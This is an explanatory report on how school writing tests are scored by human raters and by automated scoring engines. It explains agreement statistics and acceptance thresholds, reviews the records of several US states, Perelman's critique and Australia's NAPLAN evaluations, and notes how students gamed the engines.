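# Machine scoring of school writing tests with human checks on a sample of essays

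## How school writing tests are scored by people and by machine

Testing specialists use the term *constructed response* for any answer the student writes, from one sentence to a full essay. Scoring one takes judgement, unlike checking a multiple-choice answer against a key, and a large state test produces hundreds of thousands of answers to a single question. Testing companies traditionally hired people to read them. Several public school systems now do most of the scoring with a *scoring engine*, software trained on human-scored answers to predict the score a person would give to a new one. In this design, known as *hybrid scoring*, the engine scores every answer and people also score a fraction of them. Hybrid scoring is cheaper and faster than human scoring, but no person reads most of the essays.

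### Rubrics and human scorers

Human scoring starts from a rubric, a scale that describes the work expected at each score. Essays on STAAR, the Texas state test, earn up to 3 points for the development and organisation of ideas and up to 2 for language conventions, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023). New Jersey's scorers also judge two traits separately, each on a scale from 0 to 3 or 0 to 4. They score holistically, matching the whole answer to a level rather than adding up points for particular features. The state's current *Writing Rubrics for the NJSLA-A and the NJGPA-A* treats the answers as first drafts, so a score does not show how a student plans and revises.

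Scorers need agreed examples to know what phrases like "well developed" mean. The New Jersey Department of Education's *Technical Report New Jersey Student Learning Assessments Spring 2024* explains how Pearson, which scores the state's essays, produces these examples. Teachers and administrators first meet for "range-finding", where they read real student answers and agree on a score for each. From these answers Pearson compiles an anchor set, with clear cases of every score and notes on why each earned it, and practice sets that include answers near the border between two scores. Trainees then score three qualification sets of ten answers. To qualify, they must match the approved scores on at least 70% of ratings in two of the sets, reach 70% on each trait in at least one set, and come within one point on 96% of all ratings.

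Checks continue during live scoring. About one in every 26 papers a scorer sees already has an approved score, and the scorer cannot tell which one. Scorers who exactly match the approved score on fewer than 65% of these papers get extra coaching and then a test. Pearson removes those who fail the test from the question and deletes every score they gave on it.

Pearson's software also sends at least 10% of answers, chosen at random, for a second read. Scorers do not know whether an answer already has a score. If the two scores differ by one point, the first human score stands. If they differ by more, a third scorer reads the answer, and a senior member of staff settles any wide gap that remains. Texas has a stricter rule for the essays that people score there. Two people read each essay and the state adds their scores, so a 2 and a 3 for ideas become 5 out of 6. If the two scores differ by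 more than one point, the state replaces both with double an expert's score.

### Training a scoring engine

An engine needs human scores before it can produce any of its own. *Ohio’s Machine-Scoring Process*, a state guide updated in March 2018, sets out one version of the procedure. Scorers mark all the answers to a trial question, then mark 2,500 randomly chosen ones a second time, and a third person resolves every discrepancy. The state's contractor at the time, AIR, trained the engine on 2,000 of these answers and kept about 500 back. An engine can fit its training essays closely and still do badly on new ones, and the held-back answers are there to expose that. (If the contractor keeps adjusting the engine until it does well on the same 500, the test loses some of its value.)

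New Jersey trains its engine partly on answers from the live test. People score the first answers that come in, and the engine takes over once it has enough examples. Top scores can be scarce, so Pearson aims for at least 40 answers at the highest score points. With only a few such examples, the engine would have little basis for scoring other excellent essays.

The software turns each essay into numbers. According to the Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, the Texas engine measures syntax, spelling, grammatical correctness, text complexity, paragraphing and sentence variety, along with features tied to the meaning of the answer. One technique for analyzing meaning, latent semantic analysis, represents what a passage is about, so two passages can count as similar even when one replaces the other's words with synonyms. Pearson uses it to check for plagiarism,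 and the New Jersey Department of Education notes that this check shares techniques with automated essay scoring.

Training then finds the weight to give each feature. In the usual design, which Barkaoui and Woodworth describe as a linear weighting, the formula is

predicted score = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₃x₃ + …

where each x is a measured feature of the essay and each b is a weight, chosen so that the predictions come as close as possible to the human scores. The result is rarely a whole number. A prediction of 2.9 rounds to 3, and so does 2.6, though the second is much nearer the border. The Texas engine works differently at this last step: it calculates a probability for every possible score and reports the most probable one.

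The engine scores an essay by measuring features that tended to go with high scores in the training essays, which doesn't require it to understand the essay. *How does the e-rater engine compare to human raters?*, published by the large American test maker ETS, says that ETS's e-rater engine "doesn't have the ability to read". A person, by contrast, can notice that a student's evidence contradicts the claim it is meant to support. Still, ETS reports that on certain essay tasks in the GRE, a test for admission to graduate school, and the TOEFL, a test of English as a foreign language, e-rater agrees more closely with a human rater than two human raters agree with each other. ETS limits this statement to essays that people score for the quality of the writing and not for the correctness of the content.

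The engine also reproduces the habits of the people whose scores it was trained on. Foltz (2012) describes the aim as predicting the scores that "the same scorers" would give to new answers. If those scorers mark long essays too generously, accurate predictions of their scores will be too high as well.

### Dividing the work

The most expensive arrangement has two people score every essay. In a cheaper one, which ETS used on the GRE and TOEFL, one person and a scoring engine score each essay. *Evaluation of the e-rater Scoring Engine* (Ramineni, Trapani and colleagues, 2014) describes the "check score" model for the GRE, in which ETS compares the engine's score with the person's and may bring in another reader if the two differ widely.

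Hybrid scoring in schools reverses the order, with the engine scoring first and most answers getting no human score. PARCC (2018), a consortium of states that shared a test, expected Pearson's engine to supply about 90% of the scores on its online essays, and New Jersey, a former member, assumed the same in 2024. In Texas, the engine alone scored about 72% of answers in spring 2024. In both New Jersey and Texas, a human score, if there is one, replaces the engine's as the *score of record*, the one that counts.

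Students lose a safeguard against individual scoring mistakes when people read only a sample of essays. If two people read every essay, a third person reads any essay on which they disagree badly. With sampling, a disagreement corrects the score of the sampled essay and adds to a statistic about the others, which keep their scores. Suppose an engine scores 1,000 unusual essays far too low and none of its warning rules flags them. In a 10% random check, a person would read about 100 of them. The other 900 would keep their wrong scores unless officials noticed the pattern and acted on it, or a school asked for a *requested rescore*, a human rescoring after the results are out. If no person reads an essay, nobody can recognise a good argument in an unfamiliar form or a false one in fluent prose.

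### Why an answer goes to a person

*Routing* means sending an answer from the engine to a human scorer under a fixed rule. States route answers for different reasons, and the reason determines what they can learn from the human score.

The *random check sample* is selected by chance. Because every answer the rule covers has the same probability of selection, agreement in the sample estimates agreement across all of them. A large sample makes this estimate precise. With 30,000 sampled answers and 55% agreement, the margin of error is about 0.6 of a percentage point either way. However, the estimate is an average and does not identify which unsampled answers have the wrong score.

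Other answers go to a person because they are unusual. The engine attaches a label called a *condition code* to answers that are blank, too short, copied, off topic or otherwise unusual. For example, a person should score an answer full of words that never appeared in the training essays, because the engine has no sound basis for predicting its score. Some codes lead to an automatic zero instead of a human reading.

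The remaining reason is low confidence. A *confidence value* is an estimate of how likely the engine's score is to match a human's. In Texas, a separate statistical model produces it, trained on cases where the engine did and did not match people. In New Jersey, Pearson uses the engine's raw decimal predictions. It groups them into bands 0.2 wide, calculates how often the engine agreed with people in each band, and sends human readers the answers in bands where agreement was low. These answers typically have raw predictions like 3.4 or 3.6, where two human readers might well have split between 3 and 4.

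Adding low-confidence answers to the random sample would make the engine look worse than it is overall, because these are answers it probably scored wrong, and agreement on them should be poor. Leaving them out of a test can make the engine look better than it is. PARCC explains that when an engine failed the tests for a particular question, Pearson raised the confidence level an answer needed to avoid being sent to a person, then retested the engine on only the answers it would still score. This is a reasonable way to decide which answers need a person, but a pass applies only to the answers left after the harder ones are removed, and the engine may do much worse on the rest.

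These reads work as a check only if the human scorer does not see the engine's score. A scorer who is hesitating between 2 and 3 and sees that the engine gave a 2 has a reason to choose 2, so the resulting agreement would partly measure deference. Texas withholds the engine's score for this reason. Even scorers who read blind learned the rubric from the same kind of anchor papers as the people whose scores trained the engine. They will catch the engine departing from those people's scoring, but not a bias that the engine and those people share.

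### Measuring agreement

*Exact agreement* is the percentage of answers to which two scorers give the same score:

exact agreement = 100 × (answers with identical scores) ÷ (all answers)

The rate of exact agreement is easy to understand, but it treats a one-point difference the same as a three-point difference and doesn't correct for matches that would happen by chance.

*Quadratic weighted kappa*, or QWK, deals with both problems. It squares the difference between the two scores on each answer, so that a three-point miss counts nine times as much as a one-point miss. It then compares the average squared difference with the average that would result from pairing the two sets of scores at random:

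QWK = 1 − (observed average squared difference) ÷ (average squared difference by chance)

Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

The *standardized mean difference*, or SMD, shows whether one scorer is more generous on the whole:

SMD = (engine's mean − human mean) ÷ (pooled standard deviation)

The pooled standard deviation is the square root of the average of the two variances. Dividing the gap by it shows how large the gap is relative to the spread of the scores. Some reports subtract in the other order, which changes only the sign.

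Here are ten invented essays, scored from 0 to 3.

| Essay | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Engine | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1.6 |
| Squared difference | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

The scores match on essays 1, 2, 4, 8 and 9, so exact agreement is 50%.

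The observed average squared difference for QWK is 0.5. The chance figure comes from pairing each of the ten human scores with each of the ten engine scores. The squared differences over those 100 pairs add up to 270, an average of 2.7. QWK is therefore 1 − 0.5 ÷ 2.7, or about 0.81.

The human scores have a variance of 1.45, and the engine's scores have a variance of 1.24. The average of the two variances is 1.345, and its square root is 1.16. The means differ by 0.1, so SMD is 0.1 ÷ 1.16, or about 0.09.

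Half of these students got a different score from the engine than from the person, even though QWK is 0.81. QWK is high because the misses are small compared with the distance between the weakest and strongest essays. When the scores span a narrower range, misses of the same size can produce a much lower QWK. Suppose the person gives five essays a 1 and five a 2, and the engine raises two of the 1s to 2 and lowers three of the 2s to 1. Exact agreement is again 50% and every miss is again one point, but the observed and chance figures are now both 0.5, so QWK is 0.

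Real tests show the same effect. PARCC reported 70.7% exact agreement and a QWK of 0.72 for written expression in grade 3 in 2018. In grade 4, exact agreement was lower, at 67.6%, but QWK was higher, at 0.81. For Texas grade 7 essays in 2024, the ideas score, which runs from 0 to 6, had a QWK of 0.90 but exact agreement of only 53.8%. A parent therefore cannot tell from QWK alone how likely a human scorer is to give a child the same score as the engine. A mismatch does not show that the engine was wrong, since human scorers also differ from each other.

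SMD hides even more, because errors in opposite directions cancel. The engine scored three of the ten essays too high and two too low, but its average barely differed from the human average. A developer can also bring the SMD close to zero by rescaling an engine's scores after training to match the mean and spread of the human scores, but this doesn't make the engine any better at telling a strong essay from a weak one.

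Overall figures can also hide poor accuracy on a rare score. In *Exploring the Utilities of the Rationales from Large Language Models*, Jiao, Choi and Hua (2025) compared scoring from the essays with scoring from rationales that GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 wrote about them. Scoring from the essays generally had the higher QWK, but scoring from the rationales was more accurate on the few essays that deserved a 0.

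### The usual thresholds

Most programmes accept an engine if it passes a few numerical tests. Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) between engine and human scores should be at least 0.70, and no more than 0.10 below the QWK between two humans. The standardised mean difference (SMD) between engine and human scores should be within 0.15 of zero. The rate of exact agreement should be no more than 5.25 percentage points below the rate between two humans. For example, if two people agree exactly on 70% of essays and have a QWK of 0.84, the engine must agree exactly with a human on at least 64.75% of essays and have a QWK of at least 0.74.

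The QWK and SMD limits come from *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring* (Williamson, Xi and Breyer, 2012). According to Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores* (2023), the reasoning behind 0.70 is that it attributes roughly half of the variance in scores to the scoring model and the rest to error (0.70 squared is 0.49). Williamson and colleagues' specific guidelines were for engines that complement human scoring on high-stakes tests, which differs from scoring most essays alone. Their framework also includes examining how scores relate to independent measures of writing and what the consequences are for different groups of students, which the numerical limits don't measure.

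The origin of the 5.25-point rule is less clear. The Texas Education Agency credits it to PARCC (2015), apparently the study that THE Journal's *Automated Engines Score Essays Like Humans* (2016) describes. In that study, Pearson and ETS trained their engines on 75 essay questions and compared the results with human scores. ACT (2023) gives an almost identical limit of 5.125 points and traces it to the publisher McGraw-Hill Education CTB in 2014, so the idea may be older than PARCC's version.

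The ten invented essays would meet the 0.70 minimum for QWK and the 0.15 limit on SMD. Whether they passed the two relative tests, on exact agreement and on the drop in QWK, would depend on how closely two humans agreed. The relative tests do not apply to the combined essay scores in Texas. Each combined score is the sum of two reads, with no second human sum to compare it with, and the state applies only the QWK minimum and the SMD limit.

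An engine can also pass these checks and still predict scores poorly. Casabianca and colleagues favour a measure of how well the engine predicts the average score that many human raters would give an essay, compared with guessing the overall mean for every essay. They found one question on which the engine passed comfortably, with a QWK of 0.86 and an SMD of 0.01, but reduced error by only a quarter compared with guessing the mean.

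Another weakness of the relative limits is that they fall when human scorers are inconsistent. If a question is so badly written that human scorers agree only 55% of the time, an engine can pass with 49.75% agreement. PARCC also compared its engine with fixed targets, including 65% exact agreement, but did not base its decision to use the engine on them, noting that the engine would probably miss any target that human scorers missed. New Jersey's main test avoids the problem by requiring the engine to match experts' scores on a set of already scored papers at least as often as human scorers do. Pearson could not make that comparison for many of the questions on which it trained the engine in 2024, so it used the 5.25-point rule instead.

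## Utah and the first states to let machines score most essays

### The first state programmes

Pennsylvania was trying out machine scoring by 1999. In three pilots over three years, students in grades 6, 9 and 11 took reading and writing tests online, and an engine called IntelliMetric scored their essays. Trotter (2002, *States Testing Computer-Scored Essays*) reported that officials considered the engine and human scorers about equal, but that the state had no immediate plans to give up paper tests.

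States were attracted to machine scoring partly because it could save money. Human scorers earned about $12 an hour, and usually two of them read each essay. Illinois was paying $6.5 million to score 1.2 million pieces of student writing, or more than $5 each. States also wanted faster scoring, since results often took months to reach schools. Vendors also promised consistency. An executive at Vantage Learning, which made IntelliMetric, told Trotter that the engine "scores the first and last essay the same". Consistency is an advantage over human scorers, who get tired, but an engine that scores a certain kind of essay too low will do so every time.

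Indiana moved from a trial of machine scoring to regular use. In spring 2002, about 29,000 students joined a trial of ETS's e-rater on a voluntary end-of-course test in eleventh-grade English, separate from the state's high-stakes exam. For two years, people and e-rater both scored the essays, and VOA Learning English reported that officials saw almost no difference between the two. Schools could then choose between online tests with machine scoring and paper tests with human scoring. According to Government Technology's *Looking for Answers*, 80% of schools chose the online version. Their results came back in three days instead of two months, and the average cost of a test fell from about $30 to $15.

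Stan Jones, Indiana's commissioner of higher education, conceded that a good English teacher would grade better than the engine. But the state's human scorers were temporary employees who spent about three minutes on each essay. The engine handled essays of personal opinion well but struggled with answers that needed knowledge from the curriculum, and Indiana had abandoned machine scoring by 2007. A federal trial, *Online Assessment in Writing*, found that automated scores did not agree with those of human readers.

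### West Virginia's 5% check

West Virginia came closer to the hybrid scoring that states use now. In 2005 it became one of the first states to adopt machine scoring for both classroom work and state tests, according to Rich, Schneider and Brot's *Applications of Automated Essay Evaluation in West Virginia*. Before that, the state brought teachers to Charleston each summer to score essays and paid for their time, lodging and meals. A state official quoted in T.H.E. Journal's *The Surprising Truth About Writing Auto Graders* (2013) said West Virginia could afford to do this for only three grades. With machine scoring, it could test every grade from 3 to 11.

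From 2009 the essay counted towards each student's result in reading and language arts, and so towards how the state judged schools. Hixson and Rhudy (2012) describe the procedure in *Findings from the 2011 West Virginia Online Writing Scoring Comparability Study*. The engine scored five traits, such as organisation and mechanics, from 1 to 6, and the state used the average. The vendor, CTB/McGraw-Hill, had people score 5% of the essays to check the engine, and the rest normally had no human reader.

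West Virginia also ran its own check every year. In October 2011, 43 educators rescored 2,550 randomly selected essays, with two people scoring each one. The engine's average was 0.15 of a point below that of the human scorers used for the comparison, and in grade 9 it was 0.33 below. The two human scorers' averages differed by less than 0.01. Hixson and Rhudy thought the engine's gap was too small to matter in practice, but they warned that the educators had trained on only ten papers and were not experts.

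To allow for that inexperience, the study looked separately at scorers it classed as "calibrated". Scorers earned that label by matching the engine's scores exactly on at least 60% of their training ratings, taking the median across papers. Selecting people who already agree with the engine raises agreement whether or not the engine is right. Even so, the engine's average remained 0.125 of a point below the calibrated scorers' average.

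The official quoted in T.H.E. Journal said that the engine usually agreed with a person more closely than two people agreed with each other. But in the 2011 figures, two people gave the same score more often than a person and the engine did in five of the nine grades, and less often in the other four. The official also admitted that essay length counted towards the score. Some students had noticed this and repeated one well-written paragraph several times, which the engine did not always detect.

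*Findings from the 2012 West Virginia Online Writing Scoring Comparability Study* (Hixson and Rhudy, 2013) deferred to the vendor's studies with expert scorers for evidence that machine and human scoring were comparable. It recommended keeping the annual exercise mainly as training for teachers. By May 2016 West Virginia had stopped scoring by machine, according to state officials' reply to activists, reported in NYC Public School Parents' *How you can help unmask Common Core* (2016).

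### The 2012 competition

Until 2012, most of the evidence for scoring engines came from the companies selling them or from single states. That year the Hewlett Foundation, a Californian charity, paid for a comparison of nine engines on the same essays. Education Week (2012) linked the project to the Common Core, shared school standards that many states had adopted and that called for better tests. Mark Shermis of the University of Akron led the comparison with Ben Hamner of Kaggle, a company that runs data-science contests. Kaggle also held a public contest with $100,000 in prizes for the best predictions of human scores.

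The comparison used more than 16,000 essays that students in grades 7, 8 and 10 wrote for tests in six states. The essays were grouped into eight sets, one for each question. Four questions called for a response to a reading passage, and the rest called for more traditional stories, descriptions or arguments. Most of the students wrote by hand, so typists transcribed their essays first. Each vendor trained its engine on essays with human scores, then used it to score new essays without seeing their human scores.

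Shermis and Hamner compared average scores, exact agreement and QWK. The engines' average scores were generally close to the human averages. QWK between two human readers ranged from about 0.6 on the hardest set to about 0.85 on the easiest, and the better engines came close to those figures or exceeded them. Shermis later wrote that the top two or three vendors were consistently good, while the average vendor did not always match human scorers.

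Coverage for the public mostly left out this qualification. The headline of KENW's *Can A Computer Grade Essays As Well As A Human?* (2012) continued with "Maybe Even Better, Study Says". Jon Cohen, who directed the assessment programme at AIR, a competing testing organisation, was among the more cautious. He told Education Week that people needed to be clear about the limits of the current technology.

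### Perelman's objections and the replies

Les Perelman, who had directed a writing programme at MIT, became the study's best-known critic. He argued that half of the study did not involve essays. Answers in the four sets based on reading passages averaged about 100 to 150 words, and scorers judged them largely on whether the student had understood the passage. Good agreement with human scorers on such short answers is weak evidence that an engine can judge a long argument.

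He also thought the comparison favoured the machines. The study measured human reliability by comparing one reader with another, but it compared the engines with a final score that the state had derived from both readings. A score based on two readings usually contains less of either reader's individual error, so it is easier to match.

In his most damaging criticism, Perelman used the study's own data to argue that engines gave much more weight to word count than human readers did. Human scores also rise with length, which is natural because a student with more evidence usually needs more room to present it. An engine that relies heavily on word count can therefore agree well with people on ordinary essays, but it is likely to disagree with them when a student pads an essay or writes a short and very good one. The repeated paragraphs in West Virginia were an example of padding.

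Perelman then built a program to show how badly a scoring engine could misjudge an essay. His Babel Generator (short for "Basic Automatic B.S. Essay Language") takes three words related to the question and produces about 500 words of grammatical nonsense. In *More States Opting To 'Robo-Grade' Student Essays By Computer*, a report for the broadcaster NPR, Smith (2018) describes him submitting one of these essays to the automated scoring system for GRE practice questions and receiving 6 out of 6. Perelman added that students would not lose points for false facts either, such as writing that the War of 1812 started in 1945.

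Nitin Madnani, a scientist at ETS, replied that nonsense would not get through on the real GRE because a person also scores every essay. Madnani also rejected the wider charge that students could game the engines, arguing that a student who learns to include everything an engine checks for has learned to write well. Madnani pointed out that human scorers, with two minutes for each essay, would not check for invented facts either. Peter Foltz, by then a vice president at Pearson, said that engines reward phrases such as "in conclusion" only because the teachers whose scores were used to train them did.

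Shermis replied differently, saying that engines attach a confidence value to each score and send odd essays to a person. This is the reply that matters for school tests, because Madnani's first one does not help a state that has removed the human reader. Shermis's safeguard works only if the engine detects that an essay is odd. The Babel demonstration shows that an engine can give top marks to a meaningless essay, so good agreement on ordinary essays does not guarantee sound scores on strange ones. It tested one company's system on a graduate admissions question, so it doesn't show that every state's engine would be fooled.

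The National Council of Teachers of English opposed machine scoring in *Machine Scoring Fails the Test*, a statement it approved in April 2013, but states kept adopting it. Pearson's engine scored about 34 million essays on state and national tests in 2017. In 2019, a survey by the magazine Motherboard, reposted in Big Education Ape's *Flawed Algorithms Are Grading Millions of Students’ Essays*, found that engines were the first or second scorer in at least 21 states.

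### Utah's SAGE test

Utah began using machine scoring before it adopted SAGE, the test usually associated with machine scoring in the state. From the early 2000s to 2013, students in grades 5 and 8 wrote one essay for the state's Direct Writing Assessment. The PEG (Project Essay Grade) engine began scoring these essays in 2009. In Utah Compose's *PEG*, the engine's vendor counts 344,000 answers by 2014.

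SAGE, the Student Assessment of Growth and Excellence, replaced the older tests in 2014 and required much more writing. Students in every tested grade wrote two essays in different genres. The Utah State Board of Education's *The Future of Utah’s State Assessment System* (2020) says that classrooms reportedly did noticeably more writing as a result. But the essays took time, and in 2016 the board asked to reduce the number to one per student.

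Cyndee Carter, who coordinated test development for the state, told Smith that at first a person also read every essay the engine scored. Carter said the engine's scores proved "spot-on", and by June 2018 the state let the engine alone score the vast majority of essays. Teachers got results in minutes instead of months, and the state saved money.

About 20% of essays still went to a person. Carter said this happened when the engine detected something unusual or when an essay was borderline between two scores. *NH SAS Machine Scored Items*, a description of New Hampshire's state test, gives the same two reasons.

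Humans scored 20% of Utah's essays, four times the share that West Virginia's vendor checked. But these were the essays that Utah's engine had difficulty scoring, so the human scores are little help in judging its accuracy on the other 80%. Carter did not mention a random check sample.

The earlier period, when people read every essay, would have produced an exact agreement rate for every grade and every score point. An official summarized that experience as "spot-on," which can't be compared with another state's figures.

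### The 2017–18 change to the engine

Students found ways to write unusual essays that the engine failed to detect. Carter recalled one who filled a page with the letter "b" and received a good score. Others wrote one strong paragraph and pasted it four more times, or padded their essays with long quotations from the passage or the question. The state had the software updated after each discovery. Carter thought the software was catching most of the tricks by 2018, but described the students as "very creative".

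One of these updates reached schools as an official change for 2017–18. According to Jordan School District's *Changes to the SAGE Writing Assessment Scoring Engine 2017-2018*, a handout for schools near Salt Lake City, the engine gained two condition codes:

| Code | What triggered it | What followed on the state test |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt copy match | At least 70% of the answer copied directly from the reading passages | Hand scoring, then the lowest score if the code stood |
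| Duplicate text | At least 70% of the answer made of repeated letters, words, sentences or paragraphs | Hand scoring |

An essay that was two-thirds quotation would not trigger the first code. A page of "b" would trigger the second, and so would one paragraph followed by four copies of itself. The state had presented the change to district assessment directors in July 2017, months before the spring tests. In its handout, the state said the purpose was to recognise good writing, not to penalise students, and suggested practice tests on which teachers could see whether their students were copying too much.

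Jordan School District's *Middle School Testing Updates and Reminders* (2018), dated 2 February, gave the limit for repeated text as 60%, instead of the 70% in the earlier handout. It also said that either code would result in a zero for the writing portion, whereas the handout had promised hand scoring first. An essay with 65% repeated text would therefore pass under the handout's limit but get a zero under the February notice. Teachers who saw only the notice would have had no reason to think that a person would look at a flagged essay before the student lost the marks.

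### RISE and its writing scores

Utah replaced SAGE in 2019 with RISE (Readiness, Improvement, Success, Empowerment) and cut the writing test back again, this time to grades 5 and 8. The state could no longer include writing in an English scale that ran across all grades, so a student's English score came almost entirely from reading. In 2020 a group of teachers, administrators, parents and board members reviewed the arrangement for the state, and all but one wanted an essay in every grade. The Utah State Board of Education's *RISE ELA* (2026), issued in July, still lists a required writing test only for grades 5 and 8.

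The format of the scores changed in 2025. In a memo to test coordinators in Salt Lake City's schools, Lee explained that students would now receive a composition score from 1 to 6 and a conventions score from 0.5 to 3. Schools were not to add the two together, because they measure different aspects of writing. An automated summary of a state meeting, Citizen Portal's *RISE updates* (2025), gives 3 November as the planned date for writing scores, although the English scores were already available in October.

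Lee also told schools that most grades had optional writing practice tests scored entirely by machine. Grade 7 informative writing did not, because too few students had taken the trial version, and schools would have to wait until February for another round.

Utah State Board of Education's *RISE Assessments* (2026) describes RISE as a test with immediate scores but does not give the share of essays that people read. Carter's figure of 20% described SAGE eight years earlier, so the share may now be higher or lower.

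### The classroom tool and the state test

Many Utah students also have their writing scored by machine in class, which makes complaints about machine scoring hard to interpret. Utah Compose is an optional online tool that instantly scores students' practice essays and lets them revise. It runs on PEG, the scoring engine used in the old Direct Writing Assessment, but the state lists it separately from RISE, and its scores are not RISE scores.

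The distinction was less clear before SAGE. In *In Defense of Utah Write* (2013), a teacher with 241 English students wrote that an earlier classroom program, Utah Write, used the same algorithms as two state tests. With the program, students could resubmit an essay up to 50 times, which would have produced too many drafts for the teacher to comment on by hand. Most complaints the teacher heard were about this program. One mother objected that no real person had graded her son's paper, which she thought deserved better than a B-minus. But the teacher had set the final grade, and would have given a C-plus if the program had not scored the paper more generously.

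She could complain because she could compare the paper with its grade. Families get much less information from state test scores, and few would suspect a one-point error on an essay written months earlier. Errors in a student's favour produce no complaints, since students like the one with the page of "b" have no reason to report a good score.

Utah's machine scoring had critics. One, quoted in *Robo Grading Student Essays Is Garbage* (Ravitch, 2018), called it "ludicrous" and doubted that an almost instant score could reflect good writing. But no large public dispute followed, which is some evidence against a sudden, large failure, since schools would probably have noticed if the engine had given thousands of capable students the lowest score. Smaller or steadier errors could have continued unnoticed for years, especially after 2019, when the state tested writing in only two grades and the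 results no longer affected the main English score.

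## Australia's plan to machine-mark NAPLAN writing and its rejection, 2012 to 2018

### NAPLAN and its ten writing scores

While Utah was moving most of its essay scoring to an engine, Australia was preparing to do the same for a national test. NAPLAN, the National Assessment Program – Literacy and Numeracy, tests students in Years 3, 5, 7 and 9 annually. The Australian Curriculum, Assessment and Reporting Authority (ACARA) oversees it, but the federal, state and territory education ministers, who at the time met as the Education Council, must agree to any major change.

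In the writing test, students respond to a prompt with either a story or a persuasive essay. Scorers, whom Australians call markers, score each piece on ten criteria. Nine are the same for both types of writing: audience, text structure, ideas, vocabulary, cohesion, paragraphing, sentence structure, punctuation and spelling. The tenth is character and setting for a story, and persuasive devices for a persuasive essay. Some criteria count for more than others. For a story, audience is worth up to 6 points and paragraphing up to 2, out of a total of 47.

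One rubric covers all four year levels, and schools use the separate scores to plan their teaching. *NAPLAN Online Automated Scoring Research Program*, by Lazendic, Justus and Rabinowitz, reproduces an example from Victoria's guide for teachers. At one school, around 60% of Year 3 students scored 1 for character and setting, while the most common score in the state was 2, so the guide recommended work on that skill. A scoring engine for NAPLAN therefore had to predict ten scores that measured different things, as well as produce an accurate total.

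Human scoring took several months because the states had to set up marking centres and hire, train and monitor staff to mark about 900,000 essays. The delay became more noticeable when ACARA began moving NAPLAN online, because a computer could score the reading and numeracy tests while students were still taking them. ACARA at first hoped to use machine scoring from 2017, according to iTnews' *How Australia plans to mark NAPLAN with cognitive computing*. In November 2015 its chief executive, Robert Randall, said parents and teachers would get writing results within two weeks of the test, as The Educator's *Automated essay scoring ‘as reliable as human markers’* reported.

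### The 2015 evaluation of four engines

Randall was announcing the results of ACARA's *An Evaluation of Automated Scoring of NAPLAN Persuasive Writing* (2015). In a 2012 pilot of online testing, students from all four year levels had typed a persuasive essay in answer to the same question, and two people had scored each essay. ACARA gave four companies 1,014 of these essays with both sets of human scores to train their scoring systems. It then tested the systems on another 339 essays, which it supplied without scores.

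All four companies had taken part in the 2012 American comparison of engines. Pearson entered its Intelligent Essay Assessor, and Measurement Incorporated entered PEG, the engine Utah had used. Pacific Metrics entered CRASE, the Constructed-Response Automated Scoring Engine. MetaMetrics entered the Lexile Writing Analyser, which, unlike the other engines, was not trained on the question. It placed each essay on a general scale of text complexity and then converted the result into scores for the ten criteria.

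ACARA reported correlations for the separate criteria and QWK for the total score. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly, though one scorer may still be harsher than the other. The table compares the agreement between the two people with the agreement between each engine and the first person.

| Score | Two people | Four engines with the first person |
|---|---|---|
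| Audience | 0.83 | 0.81 to 0.86 |
| Ideas | 0.79 | 0.75 to 0.82 |
| Persuasive devices | 0.74 | 0.75 to 0.79 |
| Cohesion | 0.67 | 0.62 to 0.70 |
| Punctuation | 0.77 | 0.64 to 0.76 |
| Spelling | 0.85 | 0.81 to 0.87 |
| Total (QWK) | 0.79 | 0.73 to 0.77 |

On the total score, all four engines agreed with the first human marker slightly less well than the second marker did. The engines' QWK with the second marker ranged from 0.72 to 0.82. ACARA concluded that the engines were as good as people or better, because the margins of error overlapped. But the margins were so wide that the comparison could not have detected a moderate difference. For the two markers' total scores, QWK could plausibly have been anything from 0.63 to 0.87. ACARA also wrote that the margins overlapped for every criterion, but in its own figures they did not overlap for punctuation, where one engine's margin ended at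 0.70 and the two markers' margin began at 0.71.

The mix of ages also made high agreement easier to reach for both human markers and engines. Year 3 students wrote 118 words on average and had a median score of about 19, while Year 9 students wrote 371 words and had a median of about 33. An engine that could do little more than tell a young child's essay from a teenager's would still have produced a fairly high correlation.

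ACARA said the engines could play "a central role" in the online test. It promised further research with more students and more questions, covering stories as well as persuasive essays. It also promised to look at whether machine scoring would change how students wrote and how teachers taught writing.

### The larger study of CRASE

The follow-up tested only CRASE. Lazendic and colleagues used 11,674 essays that students wrote in 2015 and 2016 on twelve questions, eight persuasive and four narrative. For each question, they used about a third of the essays to train the engine, a third to adjust it and a third to test it blind. ACARA used the usual American limits on SMD and on the drop in QWK, but allowed exact agreement to fall at most 5 percentage points, rather than 5.25, below the rate for two people.

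CRASE scored responses to twelve questions on ten criteria, so each test covered 120 cases. It met the SMD limit in 117 cases, the QWK limit in 113 and the exact agreement limit in 104. One story question accounted for four of the seven QWK failures, and human scorers had also found it hard to score. Lazendic and colleagues judged CRASE equivalent to experienced human scorers on the other eleven questions. That is a fair description of the total scores, but CRASE passed all three tests on every criterion for only three questions.

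Many of the failures were on paragraphing, punctuation and sentence structure, which critics of machine scoring tend to regard as the easy part. On one story question, two people agreed on the paragraphing score for 88% of essays, while the engine and a person agreed for 76%. The engine did better on ideas. On a story question for younger students, it agreed with an ordinary human scorer on the ideas score for 60% of essays, compared with 54% for two ordinary scorers.

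The strongest writers had more reason to worry about machine marking. On a persuasive question, the expert scorers gave about 2% of essays a 5 for audience, while CRASE gave no essay a 5. Top scores were so rare that missing them barely affected the overall agreement figures.

CRASE's scores also separated a student's strengths from their weaknesses less clearly than human markers' scores did. On one persuasive question for older students, the average correlation between the ten criteria was 0.69 for human scores and 0.82 for CRASE's. The pattern was the same on the seven other questions from 2016. CRASE predicts all ten scores from the same 26 features, so an essay that is good overall tends to score well on all of them. Lazendic and colleagues found that this had little effect on total scores, but said it needed monitoring. It would matter more to a teacher following the Victorian guide,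 who needs to know, for example, whether a student has good ideas but poor cohesion.

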